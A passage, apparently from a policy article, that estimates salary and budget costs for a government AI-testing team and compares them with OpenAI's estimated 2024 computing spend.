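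Of the 100 salaries, 85 are above the usual federal cap of about $197,000, so Congress would have to allow an exception. Keeping to the cap would save less than $6 million a year, or about 9% of the total, but the team would probably lose many of its best candidates. Doubling every salary would add about $31 million.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing alone in 2024. At that rate, the team's annual budget would have paid for just over three days of OpenAI's computing, and the company has grown much larger since. The government doesn't need to spend nearly as much as a developer, because testing a finished model costs far less than training one.
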